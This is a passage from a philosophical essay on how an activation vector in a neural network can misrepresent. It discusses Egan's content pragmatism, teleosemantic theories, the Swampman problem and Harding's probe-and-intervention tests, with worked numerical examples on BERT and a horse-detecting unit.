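In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Egan explains how error can exist if content is only a gloss. She distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. Her main example is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision, which takes the light intensity at each point in an image, smooths the values and finds where the intensity changes sharply. The input and output numbers are the filter's mathematical content. The filter would compute the same function if it were in an ear instead of an eye.

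To explain how the animal sees its surroundings, researchers add that some of the resulting states represent edges. This is cognitive content. In dim light, a shadow may cause the same state, and the visual system then misrepresents the shadow as an edge, even though the mathematics has gone as usual. Egan says that we attribute a misrepresentation when a mechanism does its usual computation but the computation fails to accomplish the task we set out to explain, such as seeing what is where. Mathematical content can also be wrong, if the mechanism malfunctions and outputs the wrong value.

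This separates two of the horse unit's failures. When a faulty chip switches the unit on at random, the unit has the wrong value for its inputs, whatever we take it to be for. When the unit fires in response to a cow at night, it has the value it should have given its inputs, so firing is a mistake only relative to the task of recognising horses.

A change in the explanation can also change which responses count as errors. Egan imagines a planet where light behaves differently and the same visual mechanism tracks shadows instead of edges. A textbook for Earth would describe the mechanism's states as representing edges, and one for the other planet would describe them as representing shadows. A textbook for both planets might use "edgedows", a made-up word that covers both. A response to a shadow is an error under the Earth description but would presumably be correct under the joint one. So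 Egan doesn't need to rule out contents like "horse or cow at night". That label might suit somebody comparing networks trained on different animals, but it would be a poor way to explain how the network recognises horses.

The shifted thermometer's reading is wrong for someone who wants the temperature in Celsius, but someone who only wants to know whether the room is getting warmer can use it without error. Egan thinks the visual system's errors similarly depend on a task, but Burge would disagree.

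*Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi 2026), a review of Egan's 2025 book, defends the realist side with another instrument, the aneroid barometer. It measures air pressure, but it can also serve as an altimeter because pressure falls with height. Orlandi says that what matters is what a state represents, and is designed to represent, within its system. When a storm lowers the pressure, the pointer may show the correct pressure but the wrong height. This doesn't show that the altimeter has no definite function. Likewise, a brain state could have meant something else in another animal, but that doesn't show that it has no meaning in this one.

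Orlandi's point weakens Egan's argument, but it doesn't establish realism. We know the altimeter's job because somebody chose it. To show that a brain state or an activation vector has a definite job of its own, we need to find something that determines that job, as somebody's choice determined the altimeter's.

### Can assigned content explain behaviour?

If researchers assign content for their own purposes, it is hard to see how that content could explain what a system does. When someone who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella, we expect the belief to be part of the reason. Orlandi asks why the description "believes that it is raining" picks out the state that leads to taking an umbrella, rather than one that leads to uncontrollable laughter. A realist can answer that the person really has an internal representation of rain. If the content were only our way of talking, it would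 seem to be luck that the description picks out the right state.

Egan replies that the mechanism, the function it computes and some general facts about the environment are enough to explain why the animal succeeds, so the explanation doesn't depend on the content. In Marr's theory, one such fact about the environment is that sharp changes in light intensity often occur at the boundaries of objects. The word "edge" then shows how this explanation answers the original question of how the animal sees. The label isn't arbitrary, because it depends on what the state tracks and on how the rest of the system uses that state. This also explains why some labels work much better than others, so their success needn't be luck.

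She adds that a theory meant to explain how meaning fits into nature makes no progress if it assumes states that already have meaning. She has also turned the objection against realists. Shea (2019), replying to reviewers of his own account in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, reports her charge that, on his account, content explains nothing. If causes and correlations already explain the behaviour, a realist too has to say what content adds.

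Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, use scientific practice to argue against Egan's reply. They say neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something they already have in mind, such as a feature of the stimulus, and revise both the signal and the label as they go, rather than first finding a vehicle and then choosing a label for it. Mace and Roskies conclude that content can't be separate from the theory, and that Egan separates them to avoid having to explain content. She has written that pragmatic content incurs "no explanatory debt".

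Their description fits interpretability research, where a probe can't find a part-of-speech direction until somebody supplies part-of-speech labels. But a label can help researchers find a vehicle without being a fact about the vehicle. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms, but they object that it would leave out how scientists arrived at it. This is a good objection to Egan's view as an account of scientific practice, but a weaker argument that the brain, or BERT, has contents that don't depend on researchers.

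Egan can still accept that BERT would have given a different answer if the vector at "waltzes" had been in the state that usually goes with nouns, because this is a claim about the vehicle. But she gives up the idea that the vector was wrong regardless of anyone's interest in grammar.

Pragmatism about content is easier to accept for networks than for people. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, suspects that pragmatism about mental content, when pressed, turns into one of the views it was meant to replace. One problem is a regress of interpreters, since the researchers' purposes have content that also needs explaining. But when the system is BERT, the regress may end with the researchers, because they are human and their thoughts may get their content in some other way. Someone could therefore agree with Burge about monkeys and with Egan about networks.

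## Where a network's standard could come from

A realist about a network's contents needs something other than a researcher's purposes to determine what an activation vector is supposed to represent. The best-developed proposal is teleosemantics, a family of theories in which the standard of correctness comes from a function, which in turn comes from selection, learning or design.

### How a function makes error possible

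A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because animals with hearts survived as a result of the pumping, while the noise made no difference. A function in this sense is an effect that helps explain why a part exists or persists. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because its history hasn't changed, so it is failing to perform that function.

Some parts of a system have the function of being in a certain state when a particular condition holds in their surroundings. Teleosemanticists identify misrepresentation with a failure of this function, in which the part enters the state when the condition doesn't hold. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that evolution preserved because their firing correlated with edges. Such a cell misrepresents when it fires and there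 is no edge.

Covariation still matters on this view, since selection requires a correlation to act on. But the function depends only on the correlations that helped, so a state's other triggers need not belong to its content. A part can also have a function that it usually fails to perform. Ruth Millikan, who set out an early version of teleosemantics in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), points out that very few sperm fertilise an egg, although that is their function.

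### What the frog's state means

Teleosemanticists disagree about which function determines a representation's content. Their usual test case is the frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing, including a black dot on a screen. Egan left the choice between *fly*, *frog food* and *small dark moving thing* to the investigator, whereas teleosemanticists hope to settle it by looking at the frog's history.

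Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) starts with states that already carry information. If an animal does better when a certain movement follows a certain state, learning strengthens the connection between them. The state then controls the movement because of what it indicated, and Dretske holds that this gives the state the function of indicating that thing. He was mainly interested in learning within one animal's life, so his account fits a trained network better than it fits an inborn reflex like the frog's. But the frog's state indicated small dark moving things as well as flies, so we still need to know which of these it has the function of indicating.

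Millikan looks at the parts of the animal that use the state. The frog's tongue and stomach benefited its ancestors only when the state coincided with something edible, so on her approach the state means roughly that there is frog food here. Neander looks instead at the parts that produce it. In her example, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, the toad's visual system evolved to respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads that did so caught more flies. She concludes that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects. On her view, a toad that snaps at a dot on a screen has represented it correctly, even though the dot isn't food.

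Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) ties content to what he calls task functions. As Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped in the past to create or preserve the disposition that leads to them. Evolution or learning from feedback can preserve a disposition, and a disposition can also persist because it helps keep an individual system going. Frogs kept snapping at small black things because those things tended to be flies, or to be nutritious, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

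| What the frog snaps at | If the state means *frog food* | If it means *fly* | If it means *small dark moving thing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Right | Right | Right |
| A small edible beetle in flight | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A black dot moving across a screen | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The frog's cells respond to small, dark, moving dots, which in the frog's history were mostly flies, and flies were food. A full explanation of why frogs snap includes all three properties, so a theorist needs a further reason to choose one as the content. Even Shea's approach, which rules out the dot, doesn't obviously settle whether the content is flies or food in general.

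This is less damaging than the disjunction problem, because a state with any of these contents can be wrong. On Neander's view, for instance, a cell that fired at a large pale stone would be in error. The theorists disagree only about which firings are errors.

The horse unit raises the same difficulty. The later layers use its firing to output "horse", but the earlier layers that produce the firing may have developed to respond to a certain outline. If the unit fires at a cow that has that outline at night, the firing is an error given how the later layers use it, but correct given what the earlier layers developed to respond to.

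### What training selects

Trainers usually grade only a network's outputs, which seems to leave the internal states without a job of their own. But the training program passes each grade back through the network. At every step it changes each weight w, one of the adjustable numbers in the network's arithmetic, by a rule such as

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w.

Here L is the loss, η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w measures how quickly the loss would rise if w increased slightly. The weights that control the horse unit therefore have their values partly because of how the unit's firing affected the loss.

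Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a network is close enough to natural selection for teleosemantics to apply. Changes to weights are not random, as mutations are, but both processes preserve some configurations over others because of their effects. They are probably right that the difference doesn't matter, particularly if learning can create functions in animals.

Training doesn't give everything in a network a function, though. If a unit hardly affects the loss, training may leave its weights close to their random starting values, and the unit then has no function, just as the heart's thumping has none. A probe might still find plenty of information there, as probes did in copies of BERT with random weights.

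The loss used to change the weights compares outputs with labels, not with horses, and labels can be wrong. Suppose the people who labelled the training pictures mistook 20 donkeys for horses. Training then encouraged the unit to fire at those donkeys. Firing at them was correct if the unit's function is to fire at whatever is labelled "horse", but it was an error that training rewarded if the function is to fire at horses. Someone who prefers the second answer can say that the labels exist because engineers wanted a horse detector, but then the standard comes partly from the engineers' purposes.

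### Four standards for one answer

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anybody hears about it. Someone then asks a language model trained before the move for the capital of Poland, and it answers "Warsaw". Whether this answer is a mistake depends on the standard of correctness.

| Source of the standard | What counts as an error | Is "Warsaw" an error? |
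|---|---|---|
| Training to predict text | Probabilities that don't match how such texts continue | No, because most people still write "Warsaw" |
| Fine-tuning for accuracy | A false answer | Yes |
| A task that the investigator stipulates | A poor score on the investigator's chosen measure | Yes in a geography test, no in a test of imitating current writing |
| The system's own later predictions | A state that leads to expectations which then fail | Only if the model's expectations conflict with something it later reads |

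Harding uses a stipulated task in her tests, which lets anyone check the result. But a different investigator could choose a different task, so failing the stipulated one doesn't show that the model was wrong by a standard of its own. The other standards are supposed to come from facts about the model or its history.

### Is a likely falsehood a mistake?

Language models usually begin with pretraining. The training program shows the model part of a text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the same cross-entropy loss that researchers use for probes, applied to the token that came next in the text.

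Suppose that 70% of the texts containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% continue with "Sydney". A model that assigns these probabilities has an average loss of about 0.88 bits, which is the lowest possible. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 has an average loss of about 2.0 bits. So pretraining would raise the probability the second model gives to "Sydney", even though "Canberra" is correct.

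If a model's only function is to predict text, a false but likely continuation is not a mistake, whether it is about Sydney or a flat earth. A high loss on one token is not necessarily a sign of a mistake either. A model that correctly gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 still has a loss of about 1.7 bits whenever "Sydney" comes next.

This answer applies to the model's output, but parts of a system can have different functions from the whole. A heart valve's function, for example, is to stop blood from flowing backwards, while the heart's is to pump it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text, since a model continuing a physics textbook would benefit from states that track the physics.

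Williams describes how such a state could coexist with false outputs. A model continuing a text by someone with poor knowledge of geography might start from a state that matches the real capitals, then adjust its answer away from the truth. After Poland's move, if pretraining had preserved a state because it matched the real capitals, that state would be wrong about Poland, even though "Warsaw" would still be the best prediction.

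It may also be that no such state exists and the model relies on how words occur together. Williams approaches this question through structural correspondence, the relation a map has to a region when distances on the map mirror distances on the ground. In 2021, for example, Abdou and colleagues reported that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activation vectors in BERT and two other language models.

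Correspondences of this kind are easy to find. The distances between states of a frog's brain could, by chance, mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore also requires that later processing be sensitive to the relations between the internal states, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match what they supposedly represent.

For a language model, that second condition is hard to test because word patterns also reflect facts about the world. "Warsaw" often occurs near "Poland" partly because it is the capital, so vectors that match the word patterns will also roughly match the facts. Williams suggests looking at cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely,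 then see which adjustment improves its performance more. If the model has only been pretrained, they should measure performance by how well it predicts text, even when the likely continuation is false.

Williams's closest example is a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues on two pretrained models. When they pushed the activations for a city away from the values that matched its real latitude and longitude, the models became worse at naming its country. This suggests that the models relied on the match. But Chen and colleagues graded the answers for truth and didn't compare the real locations with word patterns, so it remains open whether the models' success at prediction depended on a match with the world or only on a match with language.

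### Tuning a model towards the truth

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the wider worry the vector grounding problem. It is a version of Stevan Harnad's 1990 question of how symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could look up one string of symbols after another forever without learning what any of them referred to. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position, with vectors instead of symbols.

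They argue that the model needs referential grounding, a connection between its states and the things those states are about. Linking words to other words doesn't provide this. Linking words to images inside the same system doesn't either, because we can still ask what makes the images about anything. Cojocariu (2026, *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*) accepts that this is the relevant kind of grounding but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

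On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, to represent something, a state must carry information about it, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because carrying that information helped the system. They think text can supply the information, since people write about a world they see and act in. The connection is indirect, but most people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly. Williams complicates this by noting that people also write about absent, fictional and merely possible things, so a word's occurrence often has little to do with whether its referent is present.

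Coelho Mollo and Millière find the required history mainly in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network learns to predict which answers they prefer. The training program uses this network's scores to adjust the language model. If raters asked about the capital of Australia prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because "Sydney" is false, the fact that Canberra is the capital helps determine which internal states survive training. A tuned model that answers "Sydney" fails by a standard that came from its own training. Whether an internal state is also in error depends on whether training preserved it because of its accuracy.

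In a later post for the Brains Blog, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that pretraining alone is sometimes enough. They find this most plausible for formal domains such as board games, where a state that tracks the board helps a model predict the next legal move. They also infer that adding a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. An image network needs the right training history before its states can represent more than patterns of pixels.

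Training on human ratings raises the same problem as the frog. Raters can only reward answers that seem accurate to them, so if they share a false belief, tuning favours the falsehood. The model's function might therefore be to give true answers or to give answers that raters approve of. Goldstein and Levinstein note that there is no direct pressure towards truth when developers train a model to tell people what they want to hear. A defender of the first reading could reply that approval guides the model towards truth because the two usually go together, just as a small dark moving shape guides the frog to food. This is a good reply if raters check the facts, but it is weak if they can't.

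Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that this kind of tuning affects meaning much. He thinks it mainly controls a model's output without significantly altering the internal representations, and notes that earlier GPT models handled meaning in similar ways without it. Even if he is right, a process can give an old part a new function by preserving it. Feathers may have evolved for warmth, but evolution later preserved them because they helped birds fly. But tuning gives a state no function if it would have left that state alone however badly it matched the world.

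If training does give content to a model's states, that content may not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model could track features that matter for prediction or reward without categorizing the world as people do. In that case, a mismatch between a state and a researcher's label might not be an error.

### A twin with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. The duplicate, Swampman, behaves just like the original. But he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on a strictly historical theory his states have no functions and represent nothing.

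In the network version, random weights take the place of the lightning. Engineers normally give a network random weights before they train it. Suppose that, by coincidence, a new network's random weights exactly match those of the trained horse network. This will never happen in practice, but it is possible.

The two networks compute the same activation vectors from the same pictures. A probe would have the same loss on both, and changing an activation in the same way would have the same effect on the output of each. The bare information account therefore treats the two horse units alike.

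A historical theorist has to say that only the trained network misrepresents a cow at night, even though both units fire in response to it and both networks output "horse". She also has to accept that probes and interventions are evidence of representation only together with some knowledge of the network's origins.

In return, she can explain something that a purely present-day theory leaves out. The trained unit fires at horses because doing so lowered the loss, whereas the twin's unit does so by pure luck. This explains how the network came to have its abilities, but it doesn't help predict what either network will do with the next picture, so it won't satisfy anyone who wants representation to explain each output as it happens.

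Ordinary copies are less of a problem. When a company runs a model on thousands of computers, it copies the weights because the original worked, so the copies can inherit the original's functions much as offspring do. A more realistic difficulty is that someone may download a model whose developers haven't disclosed how they tuned it. If tuning for accuracy creates the standard, that person may be unable to tell from the weights alone whether a false answer fails by that standard or successfully predicts text.

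Shea tries to make the historical view easier to accept. As Landau and Keren explain, he agrees that a new Swampman has no settled content, but argues that Swampman's states can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. The random twin could likewise acquire content if engineers trained it. If they froze its weights, it couldn't learn, but it might gain functions in another way Shea allows if its successes led people to keep it running.

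This limits the problem to the twin's early life, but it has the odd result that a frozen twin could start to have content without any change in its weights. Its mistake about a cow at night would then be a misrepresentation, even though the same response to the same picture on its first day would not have been.

### Errors that a system can detect

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) propose a standard that doesn't depend on history. They take up an objection by the philosopher Mark Bickhard. What happened to a frog's ancestors is external to the frog, so it can't cause anything inside the frog now, and only an outside observer could use it to identify an error. Dretske's 1988 book argues that history explains why a state has the connections through which it acts, which partly answers the objection. But the frog still can't consult that history to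 discover its mistakes.

On this proposal, a state is supposed to indicate snakes, and not ropes, if the system itself could find out that it had mistaken a rope for a snake. A person who makes this mistake expects the rope to be able to move and bite. When those expectations fail, the person can correct the error.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya built a small simulated network to show how this could work. One of its units stands for salt and is linked to two patterns, *looking* with *white* and *tasting* with *salty*. Seeing something white is enough to activate the unit. If tasting it then doesn't produce saltiness, an error unit activates and inhibits the salt unit. Other error units respond when something is present that the network doesn't account for.

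By this standard, a simple image classifier makes no mistakes from its own perspective. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya give the example of a network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old. The network has responded correctly to the wrinkles and has no further expectation that could fail. The same is true of the horse network if it only runs once from pixels to output.

Language models are harder to classify. During pretraining, the training program calculates the loss outside the network. When a model is in use, later text may conflict with its earlier predictions. The model might have internal states that register this conflict, but researchers would have to find them. A retraction in the model's output wouldn't be enough evidence of such states, since the model could have learned to produce retractions from its training text.

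The proposal explains how an error could matter to the system that makes it. But a failed expectation doesn't guarantee that the original state was wrong. A person with a numb tongue might taste real salt and notice nothing. Errors can also go undetected, as when someone mistakes a rope for a snake and walks around it.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya allow for undetected errors by requiring only that the system could detect them in principle. What counts as an error then depends on which tests the system could in principle perform. If the salt unit's only expectations are whiteness and a salty taste, a substitute that looked and tasted the same would meet both. The state would never be wrong about the substitute, so its content would seem to be "salt or substitute", and the disjunction problem would return.

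The expectations also need content of their own. Unsalty grains count against the salt unit only if another unit represents saltiness, and something other than saltiness could activate that unit by mistake. If its content came from further expectations, those would need content too, so the theory eventually needs another source of content, such as covariation or function. Prediction therefore seems to explain how a system discovers errors better than it explains what makes them errors.

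### Does teleosemantics assume what it explains?

Wu asks how a system with no representations first comes to have any, a transition Wu calls representation genesis. For Wu, a state is a representation only if it stands for something, the system uses it in ways that are sensitive to what it stands for, and it can be wrong by a standard that comes from the system's own organisation. Wu argues that teleosemantics, predictive theories and several other approaches start too late, because they explain the transition with concepts that apply only to systems that have already made it.

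Teleosemantics allegedly presupposes representation in its account of how a system uses its states. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't require representations. But teleosemanticists give content only to states that guide behaviour in the right way, and Wu thinks that a system that uses a state in this way is already using it as a representation. If we explain how that use began in the same terms, we end up assuming some earlier representational organisation, and so on without end.

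The weak point in the charge of circularity is the step from using a state to using it *as a representation*. In the frog, certain cells fire, their firing makes the tongue shoot out, and frogs with this wiring leave more offspring. The teleosemanticist then claims that the firing has acquired a function and, with it, a correctness condition. Even if that claim is false, it isn't circular, because the description it starts from doesn't mention content.

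Wu anticipates a reply like this and answers that a physical description of a system doesn't yet explain why any of its states count as representations. This is a fair challenge to the claim that selection and use are enough, which Hutto and Myin also reject, but it doesn't show that the explanation already assumes representation. The regress doesn't start either, because each step relies on the same assumption about use.

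Wu's objection works better against theories that rely on prediction. An expectation that something will bite or taste salty already has content, so it can't explain how content first arises. Wu allows that someone could describe the predictions in purely mathematical terms, but then the theory would also need to explain how the mathematics gives rise to content.

The objection also suggests that a tuned language model is not an example of representation arising in a world that had none. The standard of accuracy in its training comes from human raters, who could already represent the world and judge whether an answer was true. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, similarly remarks that people judge success both when engineers tune a simple feedback controller and when developers tune a language model. The model can still have a function, since people can give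 functions to the things they make.

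## Testing use and error by changing activations

Suppose we have a standard of correctness for a network's internal states, based on either its training or a stipulated task. We still need to find out whether a particular activation vector is wrong by that standard, and whether it caused a mistake in the output. A probe can't show either, because it only decodes information from the vector, but changing the vector might.

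### Information, usable information and used information

Baker and colleagues sort how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation into three levels. Level 1 is the bare information account. At Level 2, a state represents something if the system could use the information in it, meaning that the information bears on the system's goals, a plausible decoder could read it, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, so that changing the state would change later processing or behaviour.

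Information can be relevant to a task but hard to decode, or the reverse. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object an animal is looking at, which matters for many tasks, but a simple decoder can't extract it until the brain has processed the signals much further. Conversely, a simple decoder might easily read the texture of a maze's walls from a rat's brain, although the texture doesn't help the rat find its way through the maze unless it can climb over the walls.

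What counts as an error also differs between the levels. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that the brain's face area responds to such an outlet exactly as it does to a face.

| Level | What makes the response a representation | What the response to the outlet is |
|---|---|---|
| 1: information | It depends statistically on what is in view | A correct representation of "face or face-like object" |
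| 2: usable information | It could help with a task, or a plausible decoder could read it | An error relative to the task of identifying people, or relative to a limited decoder that can't separate outlets from faces |
| 3: used information | It affects later processing or behaviour | An error if it makes the person act as though a face were there |

At Level 2, the researcher chooses the task and the decoder, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing at this level settles disagreements about these choices. At Level 3, the researcher starts from an actual failure and looks for its cause. For example, if a robot's hand closes on empty air, some internal state probably had the effect it normally has when an object is within reach, and that state is the misrepresentation.

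Level 3 also allows for what Baker and colleagues call misuse. For example, when someone wears the prism glasses, their visual system still has good information about where things are, but their brain uses it wrongly.

Baker and colleagues don't regard Level 3 as the best level. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound has a state that hardly affects their behaviour now, but will once they learn the language. Level 2 is better for studying that learning. Level 3 also still requires assumptions about goals, since a failure is always a failure to do something. Knowing which cells drive the frog's snapping hasn't settled what those cells represent.

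The content can also depend on what uses the state. For Baker and colleagues, the user is whatever process the state feeds into during a task. It might be the next layer, a whole animal or an outsider. For example, a security system could identify people by their brain waves and ignore whatever those patterns represented to those people.

### Harding's tests

Harding turns something like Level 3 into a procedure. She divides a network at the activation vector h, so that the earlier layers compute h from the input and the later layers compute the output from h. A task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Each input has a true label for the property of interest, or a probability distribution over labels if the truth is uncertain.

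A successful probe is enough to show that the vectors carry information about the property, which is her first criterion, because the probe's loss puts a lower bound on that information. To test whether the network uses the information and whether a vector misrepresents the property, she needs an intervention a, which replaces h with a new vector a(h).

She can't look up what a vector indicates to the later layers, because they only do arithmetic on it. So she uses a set of successful probes that could plausibly stand in for those layers. An intervention must meet each of the following conditions for every probe g in the set.

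- **Ablate.** The probe becomes less certain about the property Z: H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)), where H is entropy.
- **Control.** Probes for some other property Y barely change their answers: KL(g_Y(h)‖g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0.
- **Modify.** The probe's answer about Z moves towards a chosen distribution q: KL(q‖g(a(h))) < KL(q‖g(h)).

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

An *ablate intervention* meets the ablate condition for Z and the control condition for every other property. If it makes the output worse in the expected way, the network was using the vector's information about Z. A *correct intervention* meets the modify condition for Z, with the true label as the target, and the control condition for every other property. If it improves the output in the expected way, the vector misrepresented Z.

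The edit should change the model's output in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If we remove its information about whether the subject is singular or plural, both probabilities should move closer to 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its score may fall, but we have probably disturbed its information about tense. Harding would take this as a sign that the edit failed the control condition.

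Harding advises testing for use on inputs the network handles well, where changing activations can worsen its performance, and testing for misrepresentation on inputs it gets wrong.

### The "waltzes" test with numbers

To test for use, we could take the sentence "She waltzes across the room", which is grammatical only if "waltzes" is a verb. If BERT uses the information that "waltzes" is a verb, removing it should lower the probability BERT gives to the sentence being grammatical. Suppose this probability is 0.90 at first, and two probes that read the vector at "waltzes" correctly give "verb" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90. We edit the vector until the probes give 0.60 and 0.55. Their entropies rise from 0.29 and 0.47 bits to 0.97 and 0.99 bits, which satisfies the ablate condition. If BERT's probability for "grammatical" then drops to 0.60, and probes for other properties have hardly changed,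 BERT was probably using the information.

BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". The true label gives "noun" a probability of 1, so the divergence between that label and a probe's answer is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to "noun". Suppose we edit the vector and get these results.

| What we measure | Before the edit | After the edit | Change that matters |
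|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A: "waltzes" is a noun | 0.10 | 0.85 | Divergence from the truth falls from 3.32 to 0.23 bits |
| Probe B: "waltzes" is a noun | 0.20 | 0.75 | Divergence from the truth falls from 2.32 to 0.42 bits |
| Control probe: "waltzes" is plural | 0.97 | 0.96 | Divergence between the two answers is 0.002 bits |
| Control probe: "danced" is a verb | 0.98 | 0.97 | Divergence between the two answers is 0.003 bits |
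| BERT: the sentence is grammatical | 0.30 | 0.80 | Loss falls from 1.74 to 0.32 bits |

By Harding's definition, the vector misrepresented "waltzes" as something other than a noun. The test could have shown the researcher's proposal about "waltzes" to be false. If BERT's probability had stayed at 0.30, this vector would not have explained the mistake, and we would have had to look at other layers or give up the explanation.

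A smaller edit would be harder to interpret. Suppose probe A's probability for "noun" rose only from 0.10 to 0.40. This would satisfy both the modify condition, since the probe's answer would be closer to the truth, and the ablate condition, since the probe would be less certain. If BERT's answer improved, we wouldn't know whether the later layers had responded to "noun" or only stopped responding to "verb". The larger edit is more informative because it makes both probes favour "noun".

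The vector might indicate only that "waltzes" *can serve as* a verb, in which case it would need no correction. The test also helps us check this possibility. We could collect many words that are sometimes nouns and sometimes verbs. If the vectors indicated only what a word can be, a probe should give much the same answer about "waltzes" whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb. If they indicated which it is in the sentence, the answers should usually differ, and "John danced waltzes" would be an exception.

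### Does the test find a standard or import one?

Harding stipulates the task and the true labels. The horse unit shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose the network outputs "yes" exactly when the unit fires. Of the 1,000 pictures, the unit fires for 360 of the 400 horses, 80 of the 100 cows at night and 10 of the 500 others.

If the task is to say yes to horses, the network gets 870 pictures right. Switching the unit off for the 80 cows raises this to 950, so the unit misrepresented those cows as horses. If the task is to say yes to horses and cows at night, the network gets 930 right, and the same edit lowers this to 850. The errors now include the 20 cows for which the unit stayed off, and switching it on for them raises the score to 950. The unit and the later layers are the same in both cases.

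So the standard of correctness comes from outside the test. Given a standard, we still need the test to find out whether a particular state causes the network to fall short of it, because stipulating a standard doesn't guarantee that correcting the vector at "waltzes" will improve BERT's performance.

The test can show which internal labels matter for a task even when the task's answer key, like BERT's, applies only to whole sentences. If moving vectors towards the true part of speech reliably improves BERT's score, then the task provides a reason for those vectors to represent part of speech correctly. This is a better basis for choosing a label than a probe's ability to predict it.

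Harding says that her notion of representation is relative to a stipulated task. She wants to avoid the question of whether a model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. Someone who thinks that training fixes a network's function could use that function in place of the stipulated task. Whether some failures count as misrepresentation would still depend on the theory. For example, Harding notes that on some versions of teleosemantics, a state that works as it should in unusual surroundings does not misrepresent.

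Using probes as stand-ins for the later layers creates a more serious difficulty. The reversed unit is silent where it used to fire, but its firing still counts as the sign of a horse in the later layers. A probe trained on the reversed unit will learn that silence means "horse", so when the unit is silent for a horse, the probe gives "horse" a probability of 0.8. But the network answers "no". Fixing the answer would require switching the unit on, which would lower the probe's probability for "horse" to about 0.07. An edit that moves the probe away from the truth can't be a correct intervention, so the test detects no misrepresentation here.

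Baker and colleagues could call this misuse. A philosopher who thinks a state's content depends on how the later layers use it would say the silent unit meant "no horse" and was wrong. Harding's test favours the first answer because her probes learn from the true labels. She assumes the later layers, like the probes, can generally use the information successfully. The assumption is reasonable for a network that mostly performs well but fails for one with a systematic fault in how its parts fit together.

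### Openness to intervention is a weaker condition

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) paraphrases Harding's three criteria but changes the third. In its version, researchers take information about a property from one vector and insert it into another that lacks it. The property is misrepresentable if this predictably makes the model more likely to mistake the second vector's input for one that has the property. The paper sums up the idea by saying that representations "can be causally intervened on".

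That summary is too weak to capture error. Changing a number that scales all the activations in a layer would change the output, but we wouldn't normally say that the number had been wrong about anything. The fuller version refers to a mistake, so it needs a standard of correctness, just as Harding's does.

Their version is still useful when a model has no natural errors to correct. In ordinary operation, BERT's position numbers always match the positions of the words. But an engineer could swap the numbers for two words and see whether BERT treated the words as though they had changed places. If it did, the numbers could cause BERT to get the word order wrong. That would be enough for Harding's criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle. Her correct intervention instead tests whether a vector misrepresents its input in a particular case.

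### How hard it is to change one thing

Harding describes her interventions as ideals that real experiments only approximate. Nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property, so she suggests training several probes for each property and controlling for other properties that might explain the output instead. She allows that if some properties are so closely correlated that no edit can separate them, there may be no fact about which of them the vector represents.

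Iterative null space projection is a common method. Researchers train a linear probe for a property, remove from the vectors everything the probe relies on, and repeat with new probes until linear probes fail. This is roughly an ablate intervention, but a non-linear probe may still recover the property afterwards. The method also removes all the information that linear probes can use, while the ablate condition requires only a reduction, so it is more likely to damage other information. For example, if the directions that indicate the part of speech of "waltzes" overlap with those for "danced", removing the directions for "waltzes" will also affect the information about "danced".

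Another method uses the same arithmetic as training but changes the vector instead of the weights:

new h = h − α∇L(h).

Here L is the probe's loss against the true label, α is a small step size, and ∇L(h) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Repeating the step moves the probe's answer towards "noun". Harding proposes adding a penalty to L whenever the control probes' answers change, so that the method searches for an edit that meets both conditions.

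Replacing the vector at "waltzes" with one from another sentence, such as the vector at "tangos" in "John danced tangos across the room", is a correction only if BERT represented "tangos" correctly, which is the sort of thing we are trying to find out. As Harding points out, the swap shows what would have happened if the vector had been as it was in a different case, whereas we wanted to know what would have happened if it had been right.

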